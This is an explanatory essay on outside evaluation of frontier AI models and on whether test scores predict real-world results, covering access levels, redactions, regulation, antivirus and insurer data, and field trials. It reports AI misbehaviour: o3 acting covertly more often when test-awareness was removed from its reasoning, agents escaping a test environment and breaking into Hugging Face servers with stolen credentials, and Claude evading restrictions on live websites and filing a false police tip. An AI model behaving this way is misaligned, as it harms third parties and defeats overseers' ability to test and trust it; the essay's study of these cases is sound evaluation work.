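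Even with a secure account, an evaluator learns less from testing the public product than from testing the model behind it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. The model is also already on sale, so a warning comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

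### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outsiders who test for dangerous capabilities. These levels describe what a developer provides, unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; try versions from different stages of training and one not trained to refuse; switch filters on and off | Hazardous topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
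| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data; change how it chooses words; see the probability of each token and the filters' verdicts | Settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter activity inside the model; train it towards any objective; test the filters separately | Contents of the training data; full reports and transcripts of internal tests; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

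The probabilities at AL2 help with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a chance of only

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of seeing it even once. An evaluator who can see the probability of each token can multiply them together and calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers that the evaluator thought of checking. Further training can bring out abilities that the model's safety training taught it not to show.

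More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. Sending prompts may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal), even to an evaluator who has a full description of the training data. A large set of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

Charnock and colleagues thought in January that developers could already offer AL2 safely. They found no case of a developer giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so some private arrangements may have gone further.

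### How long the evaluator gets

Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. A short deadline can therefore make an evaluation shallow even if the developer refuses nothing, and the developer can still truthfully say that independent experts tested the model.

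Developers can reasonably object to longer testing periods because the model may change a good deal in the last month before release, so evaluators who started early might describe a model that nobody will use. But evaluators could do most of the work on an early version and rerun the most important tests on the final one, which would take much less time than starting again.

### The case for looking inside the model

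Evaluators increasingly need deeper access because models are getting better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume this evaluation awareness affects every test they run from the outside.

Its best evidence is an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have made this comparison, and might have thought the model much better behaved than it was.

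Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can still miss that it has recognised a test, because the model may not write that down. Anthropic examined activity inside its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An outsider without access to the model's internals could not have checked this measurement.

Apollo Research therefore asks developers to let evaluators see this internal activity. It also wants evaluators to be able to use the methods some developers have found for suppressing a model's awareness of tests. Its broadest proposal is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever a developer's own staff used to test a model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

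Parity would avoid arguments about what access is "appropriate", because the developer's own practice would set the standard. But a developer that never looked inside its models would not have to let evaluators do so, so parity works only alongside a minimum level of access, which Apollo also proposes. Apollo would gain from the change, because it specialises in detecting deception, which is becoming nearly impossible from the outside, but its argument is still sound. The remaining doubt is that altering a model's internal activity may also change behaviour unrelated to recognising tests, so evaluators would need to check that they had not simply damaged the model.

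### The security case for limits

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops in late 2025 on how outsiders could examine AI models securely. Google supported the project, and developers took part along with evaluators and security specialists. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the dangers into seven categories:

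- **Model theft:** somebody copies the model, or trains an imitation on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** somebody learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** an intruder alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** an attacker finds a way around the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** somebody leaks sensitive material by mistake.
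- **Credential compromise:** a thief steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the evaluation, and an intruder uses it.

A spy might well choose to break into a small non-profit evaluator rather than Google. The access that evaluators want also creates some of the dangers. Charnock and colleagues note that the token probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

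In the most relevant incident, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer cannot withdraw a leaked model or add safeguards to the copies. Most of the other examples in the RUSI study did not involve evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

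The LLaMA leak is a strong reason not to send evaluators copies of a model, but a much weaker reason to refuse them white-box access on the developer's own computers, where they can study the model without taking it away. Developers can also issue accounts that expire, record what each evaluator does, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match the protection to the danger instead of imposing a blanket restriction. The study's funding would have made a more restrictive conclusion easy to reach.

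Security explains some of these limits better than others. A stolen login is slightly less useful if it lasts a week instead of a month, but release schedules are a more likely reason for short evaluations. There is also no security reason to stop an evaluator from publishing an unfavourable opinion that reveals no secrets. Anthropic itself separates information that could help malicious people from commercially sensitive information, such as how much computing power it has. Both may be worth protecting, but only the first kind would endanger the public if published.

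### Confidentiality and review before publication

An evaluator that sees confidential evidence may be unable to show readers why it reached its conclusions. For example, readers of METR's October 2026 review have to trust METR's judgement of the withheld examples that counted against Anthropic's monitoring.

Anthropic did not use its veto over that review, though Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes in response to its comments. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators and expected better terms in future.

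Under the new arrangements, METR staff got access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that there were six of them and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, and used it on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

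Anthropic used none of its power over the October review, including its power to block publication, but made heavy use of its more limited power in November. This difference makes sense because METR had read only one report in October, and an evaluator with an employee's access sees far more that a company wants to keep secret. Deeper access may therefore produce better-founded opinions that outsiders are less able to check.

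As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike the first readers of o3's FrontierMath score. The arrangement can also reassure readers. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything else that mattered to its conclusions.

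Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since rivals could learn what to copy from a detailed account of how AI speeds up research. Anthropic could also give this reason for redacting almost any fact about its research, including an embarrassing one. METR had seen the evidence and could judge whether the reason was genuine, but it had agreed to keep the details secret. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the full report and state whether the redactions fitted Anthropic's reason.

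### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were allegedly dismissed for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

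OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had done.

Korbak gave a different account. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

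These accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to say or how to send it, and OpenAI would be entitled to object. A company that could not rely on its staff to keep secrets would probably let evaluators see less. But a company could also enforce a vague rule only against people whose disclosures it disliked. The public doesn't know which rule the three allegedly broke, so it can't tell whether OpenAI had a legitimate objection or enforced a vague rule selectively.

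Neither account suggests that OpenAI tried to stop METR from publishing, and METR's report came out before the dismissals. The effect on later investigations may be more serious. The researchers said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. If they are right, an evaluator could get every document it asked for and still not hear about a problem that nobody had written down. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without discussing the three cases, by publishing rules on what its employees may tell an evaluator.

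### Which rules give evaluators rights

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI developers to adopt a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, so that a company would not decide which of its critics were acting in good faith. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), they also proposed standard reports for flaws and a system for sending each report to every developer the flaw might affect. Software companies already run similar programmes for people who find security holes. A safe harbour protects testing and publication, but it does not give anyone access to an unreleased model.

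The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, including 20 business days for most evaluations, but its wording could be read differently.

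After release, signatories to the Code must also give selected evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data and public safety. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. However, the Code is voluntary, the developer chooses the evaluators, and an evaluator could not easily enforce these promises itself.

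California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives evaluators no right to access models or to publish their findings. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, and report how far outsiders were involved in evaluating each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, the federal government or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and gives evaluators neither right.

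The US federal government has obtained access mainly for itself. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework gives private evaluators no right to examine models or publish their findings. The government also has leverage that METR lacks. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so the public may learn little from the government's tests.

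Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside testing compulsory. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block dangerous training. The law would give evaluators access, but its main measures do not include a right to publish.

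| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Access for outside evaluators | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Proposal to developers | Protects existing accounts only | Yes, for good-faith research |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Yes, for evaluators the developer selects | Yes, with conditions |
| SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No |
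| US voluntary framework | Few details public | Government only | No |
| Amodei's November proposal | Not law | Yes | Not among its main measures |

In September, when Amodei first committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, as Gyges pointed out, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report. The comparison would hold only if a law specified who chooses the evaluators, who can remove them, and what they may publish when the company objects.

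## Whether test results predict results in use

An evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish can still produce a score that poorly predicts results in ordinary use, as CrowdStrike argued. To find out how often this happens, researchers need data on field outcomes, meaning what happens when people use a product or model for their own purposes.

### How a 99% product can let users down

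When a laboratory reports a score of 99%, that is a percentage of the samples it tested. AV-Comparatives used 200 malicious web addresses in its Real-World Protection Test of February and March 2026 and counted each equally, regardless of how many people it threatened. The laboratory states that a typical user meets the same infection routes. Even if that is true, users may meet those routes in different proportions from those in the test.

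The test machines were also better maintained than many real ones. Their other programs were up to date, so attacks on old flaws in those programs could not work. Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* found that businesses insured by At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, took about ten weeks on average to patch serious flaws. The choice of browser matters too. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* explains that Defender's filter for dangerous web addresses works most reliably in Microsoft's own browser and mail programs, so someone who uses Firefox may get different protection from the same product.

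People can also override a product. AV-Comparatives gives half credit when a product leaves the decision to the user, which amounts to assuming that half of users decide correctly. The real share who do depends on how clear the warning is and how much they want the file.

Attackers adapt as well. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), none of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email. At-Bay credits better email filters, but attackers moved to VPNs, which let staff reach a company's network from outside. Among ransomware attacks with a known entry point, the share that came through VPNs rose from 38% in 2023 to 73% in 2025. Some intruders also disable the security product itself, which then detects nothing, whatever its test score. According to NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which summarises what forensics firms and law enforcement agencies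 have seen, attackers increasingly disable EDR early in an incident.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory tests two products on malicious downloads, infected attachments and fake software updates. Most of its samples are downloads, because those are easy to collect, but users encounter the other two more often.

| Threat | Share of test samples | Share of threats users meet | Product A blocks | Product B blocks |
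|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious downloads | 90% | 40% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Infected attachments | 8% | 30% | 98% | 99% |
| Fake updates | 2% | 30% | 70% | 95% |

To get a product's overall rate, multiply its rate for each threat by that threat's share and add the results. In the test, A scores

0.90 × 99.8 + 0.08 × 98 + 0.02 × 70 = 99.1%

and B scores 98.5%, so A wins. With the users' shares, A falls to

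0.40 × 99.8 + 0.30 × 98 + 0.30 × 70 = 90.3%

while B only falls to 97.6%. A's users get infected about four times as often, although every measurement in the test was correct.

A smaller error in the proportions would also change the order. If attachments stayed at 8% and fake updates replaced some of the downloads, B would overtake A once fake updates made up a little over 4% of threats. A laboratory would struggle to know the true share that precisely.

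Now suppose B stops fake updates by showing a warning, and one user in five clicks past it. B then blocks 76% of them, and its overall block rate in use falls to 91.9%, barely better than A's. A full comparison would also weight each threat by the harm it does, since ransomware, which can close a business, is far worse than an unwanted toolbar.

Vendors use the same reasoning when it suits them. After Windows Defender lost half a point for false alarms in a laboratory test, Microsoft said that most of the files were rare and seldom used in business, so its corporate customers were unlikely to notice. The argument is fair if Microsoft's data on those files is right, but a vendor has little reason to look for weightings that lower its score.

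### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Vendors cannot simply read their real miss rate from their own data, because a product records what it blocks but normally keeps no record of a threat it fails to recognise. Someone else has to look for what the product missed. *Security Product Efficacy* (text/plain, 2025) calls measuring both misses and false alarms "kinda impossible".

Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, did this with 50 people recruited around a university campus in Montreal. The researchers sold them identical laptops below the retail price, with a Trend Micro antivirus product installed, and asked them to use the laptops as their own. Each person brought the laptop in once a month for four months, and the researchers ran diagnostic tools on it, looked for suspicious files and asked about the past month.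 Participants who attended every session got back the price of the laptop and some extra money.

The antivirus product detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops, and the researchers found missed threats on ten laptops. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), a fuller analysis, reports 20 missed threats: 12 unwanted programs such as browser toolbars, seven pieces of adware, and one fake antivirus program that demanded payment. It gives the product a detection rate of 83%, or 92% without those 12 unwanted programs. Two laboratories had given Trend Micro 98% and 99% for the same period.

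The size of the gap depends on what counts as a miss. The researchers did not calculate the last row here, but it follows from their figures.

| What counts as a miss | Caught | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the researchers found | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus program | 95 | 8 | 92% |
| The fake antivirus program only | 95 | 1 | 99% |

On the strictest definition of malware, the product did as well on the laptops as in the laboratories. The researchers were unsure whether the adware was malicious, and testing laboratories usually leave such programs out. Months later, the product still flagged none of the 19 files the researchers had kept, so slow updates don't explain the misses, and Trend Micro apparently did not consider the programs threats. But the participants had installed them unknowingly and might well have expected an antivirus product to warn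 them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that laboratories measure malware detection badly, but better evidence that they leave out some of what bothers users.

The result calls for caution for other reasons too. One laptop produced 28 of the 95 detections, so one person's habits strongly affected the rate. The 2013 paper names Trend Micro's premium home product, but the 2018 paper names a business product set to run silently, so it is unclear whether the laboratories had tested the same software that the study used. Trend Micro also paid for part of the research, though the result did not favor its product.

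The trial was more informative about the users, whom laboratory tests leave out. Of the nine people who rated their computer skills as high, seven ran into malware, compared with 16 of the other 41. With only nine people in the first group, the true difference could be anywhere from negligible to very large, but the result doesn't support the idea that skill helps people avoid malware. At least 17 of the detected threats arrived on USB sticks or external drives, so a test made up of web addresses would miss them.

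Each month, 14% to 22% of participants said they closed the product's warnings unread or read them and ignored the advice. One was worried about the computer's security but wanted "to proceed". About half of the people questioned after the product missed a threat on their laptops said they had noticed nothing odd, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of protection.

Because every participant used the same product, the trial could not show how many infections the product prevented or whether another would have done better. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues thought a comparison would need at least 200 people per product for four months. Comparing the twenty products in AV-Comparatives' March 2026 malware test would therefore take at least 4,000 people, and every vendor would have released new versions before the results came out.

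### Data from millions of computers

Microsoft can observe far more machines than any university through its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which runs monthly on more than a billion Windows computers. The tool looks for a limited set of common malware and records whether an antivirus product is working. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used a sample of more than 90 million computers with antivirus installed, from June to September 2014. Each month, between 11% and 12% of them had a product that was switched off, expired, out of date or temporarily inactive, so no laboratory score applied to them.

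The researchers then followed about 32 million computers that reported in all four months. The average infection rate was 1.33% where antivirus had worked throughout, and 21.43% where it had lapsed or was missing. This sixteenfold difference probably overstates how much protection antivirus gives. Someone who lets antivirus expire may also neglect Windows updates and download pirated games. Some malware disables antivirus, in which case the infection caused the lapse. The tool also looks only for common malware, which an up-to-date product is especially likely to catch.

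With data on this scale, researchers could also compare products. At a Virus Bulletin conference in 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues reported that the ranking of antivirus products changed with the users' age, gender and socio-economic status. As in the invented example, if different groups face different threats, or respond differently to warnings, no single ranking is right for all of them. Two of the four researchers had worked on Microsoft's antivirus software, which competes with the products they compared, but a ranking that changes from group to group doesn't obviously favour anyone.

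### What insurers can see

Cyber insurers pay when security fails, so they have a financial reason to learn which products work. The insurer At-Bay asks customers which security products they use, scans their systems from outside, and later sees who makes a claim. It bases its prices partly on the results, and loses money if it gets them badly wrong.

Tyra examined claims from 2018 to 2022 and found that customers with a separate email security product made more claims than customers without one. This doesn't show that the products increase risk. Company size is probably a confounder, because larger companies attract more attacks and also buy more security.

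Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a product halves claims for everybody, from 40 to 20 a year per thousand large companies and from six to three per thousand small ones. If 80% of buyers are large, a thousand buyers make

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 16.6 claims

If only 10% of the other customers are large, a thousand of them make

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 claims

The product works perfectly well, yet its buyers make nearly twice as many claims.

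Tyra therefore compared the products with one another rather than comparing buyers with non-buyers, and adjusted for company size, industry and location. Customers of Mimecast, the best product, had 34% fewer email incidents than customers of Barracuda, the worst. The analysis did not adjust for how customers had configured the products. Tyra argues that a product is not good for customers if they routinely set it up badly, even if it works well when its maker sets it up. Buyers without expert staff should probably agree. But companies that choose one product may also have better staff or other defences, as Tyra acknowledges, and the insurer cannot adjust for differences it has not measured.

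At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) reported that Sophos had taken first place by October 2025. It also reported that businesses with VPNs from Cisco or Citrix were nearly seven times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as businesses with no detectable VPN. Part of the difference may come from the kind of company that runs its own VPN equipment, and claim rates alone could not rule out that this explains all of it. But At-Bay also knows how the attackers got in, and in most of its ransomware cases they came through a VPN, so the kind of company is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

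According to the 2026 report, a criminal group called Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. The 60% figure doesn't show whether these products, which do well in tests, also protect customers in use, because At-Bay does not give the share of all its customers that had one. Suppose there were 10,000 customers and 50 victims, 30 of them with EDR. If 9,000 customers had EDR, 0.33% of them became victims, compared with 2% of the rest, which would make EDR look very useful. If only 4,000 had it, 0.75% of them became victims, compared with 0.33% of the rest, which would make EDR look harmful.

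At-Bay found that the few Akira victims who avoided full encryption of their files all had a leading EDR product and also paid for managed detection and response (MDR), in which outside analysts watch the alerts day and night. The monitoring plausibly helped, since two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, when an alert might otherwise go unread. But this doesn't show that everyone with MDR escaped full encryption. At-Bay adds that none of its own MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025. Because it sells MDR, it has a commercial interest in finding that the service works, whereas it has no such interest when it ranks other companies' email filters.

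*Quantifying ROI*, a survey that Sophos commissioned, also favours MDR. It covers 282 insurance claims from 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees. TechMoran's *Sophos* reports that a typical claim was $3 million for organisations with only endpoint protection, $500,000 for those with EDR or a similar tool, and $75,000 for those with MDR. Vanson Bourne, which ran the survey, says it checked the findings with regression models, which can adjust for differences between the groups.

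Even with a perfect adjustment, the survey could not show how many attacks any product stopped, because every organisation in it had made a claim. It might also make MDR look better than it is. If MDR analysts notice small break-ins that other companies never discover, their customers will make more small claims, and the typical claim will shrink even if the total damage does not. A fortyfold difference is probably too large for that to be the only cause, but Sophos also sells MDR, and buyers should not expect to save 97.5%.

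An insurer could settle the matter by offering a free year of MDR to customers chosen at random and comparing their claims with everyone else's. Random selection would deal even with confounders that nobody has thought of. If one customer in 200 suffered ransomware each year and MDR halved that, the insurer would need about 9,400 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At-Bay insures close to 40,000, which is enough for both groups. This experiment would be much closer to a vaccine trial than the decoy computers in the Oak Ridge proposal would be.

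### Good models, worse results with people

Random assignment is easier with AI models, because researchers can give a chatbot to one group without leaving the other unprotected. The clearest example of a gap between test and use comes from *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), in which Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

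When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models scored below 34.5% and 44.2% on those two tasks. They were no better than the group without chatbots at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition.

The problem was communication between participants and models, not a loss of knowledge in the models. Participants left out symptoms that mattered, as patients do, and the models did not always prompt for them. The models often listed a relevant condition among others at some point, but participants failed to pick it out. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people and predicted their results poorly, so evaluators cannot fix the problem simply by automating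 the user.

The trial still differed from ordinary use. None of the participants was ill, and a person in real pain might describe it better, or might panic. The models also dated from 2024, and a newer one that asked more questions and gave one clear recommendation might close much of the gap. That is a reason to repeat the trial rather than apply its numbers to today's chatbots.

### A trial of programmers, and its sequel

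The result of METR's best-known field trial surprised almost everyone involved. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

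The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%. Like the Montreal participants who did not notice their infections, the programmers could not tell from experience how well the tool was working. An AI developer that treats user satisfaction as evidence of usefulness could make the same mistake.

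Sceptics have often quoted this result without mentioning the follow-up. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original programmers returned, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, compared with 4% less for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the figures alone are not proof that AI had begun to help.

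METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, even for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had randomised the tasks correctly, but the tasks it received were no longer typical of the programmers' work. It concluded that the data was too unreliable to give a good estimate and began redesigning the experiment.

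A field trial therefore has its own sampling problems, which get worse as a tool becomes popular. An ethics board would let a trial ask programmers to work without AI for a morning, but soon few programmers may agree to do it.

### A gap that closed in a year

Researchers can give a model real work and have people judge the result as a customer would, a method that falls between a benchmark and a field trial. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

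The best AI agent scored 2.5%. At that time, leading models were solving more than 70% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which was a very poor forecast of their usefulness at paid work in general. The 2.5% figure was soon out of date. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

The index's success rate rose from almost zero to two in five within thirteen months. The Montreal researchers published their first full paper more than a year after their trial ended, and a fuller analysis five years later. Such delays are tolerable for antivirus software because it changes gradually, but by the time a careful trial of an AI model is published, the model may no longer be in use. METR's decision to repeat its trial was more valuable than a larger first trial would have been, because two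 measurements with a similar design show which way the gap is moving.

The index is still a test, so nobody had to negotiate with a client who changed the brief halfway through or deal with a complaint a month later. The agent scored 41.3%, which means most of its projects fell below a professional's standard, and a business that relied on it would need someone to check everything it delivered.

In programming, that check often falls to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. They may reject a fix that passes the tests because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors,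 they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so maintainers might have accepted some of the rejected fixes after one more round.

Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, has tried to build the maintainer's view into a benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison that November. This is a better target than tests alone, because developers who tune their models to it will at least move them towards writing code that people want. But the grades are still predictions, and they need to be checked regularly against what maintainers actually merge. The benchmark can also help advertise Cognition's own products.

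### Harm that nobody can wait for

All these methods require failures to be common enough to count. At-Bay can compare VPNs because its customers suffer ransomware attacks every week. Evaluators can't compare AI models by the number of epidemics they have caused, because that would require waiting for many epidemics to happen, which would be unacceptable.

A long record without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a company's AI agents complete a million tasks without a disaster. If the true rate were three disasters per million tasks, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record rules out only higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company then ran 100 million tasks a year, it could have 300 disasters a year at a rate consistent with its clean record.

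Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tasks are independent and the model doesn't change, whereas each new model starts a new record. A model that behaved well only while it lacked the ability or the opportunity to do serious damage would have a clean record until it had both. For rare catastrophes, tests have to come first, even though they predict imperfectly.

Field evidence can still help if it includes small failures of the kind that might lead to large ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

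In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. An incident record is useful mainly because it includes situations like this one, which hardly anyone designing a safety test would have thought of. It also shows the same behaviour, getting past an obstacle without permission, in enough different places to suggest a tendency of the model rather than a fault in one test. That behaviour did little harm on a tip form, but it could do a great deal in an agent with access to a company's servers.

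Anthropic also took about two months to detect the tip and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". No score for Claude's behaviour could have revealed how slow the company's monitoring was. Yet the time between a failure and its discovery may matter more than the failure itself if a future model can do damage quickly.

Some of the incidents happened during evaluations. An AI agent with a live internet connection acts on the real world even during a test. Cutting the connection protects the public, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use and perhaps easier for the model to recognise. Anthropic was right to accept that drawback while it investigated. In the longer run, evaluators will need convincing copies of websites, or real sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

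Readers can't tell how often incidents happen from a list of them unless they also know how many runs the model made. Ten unintended actions would be alarming in a thousand runs but might be very good in a hundred million. The count also depends on how hard the developer looks. A developer that reviews every transcript will find more incidents than one that waits for outside complaints, and will look worse in the press as a result. To make such records comparable, developers would have to publish how many runs each model made, what share of them anyone reviewed, and how long each incident went unnoticed.
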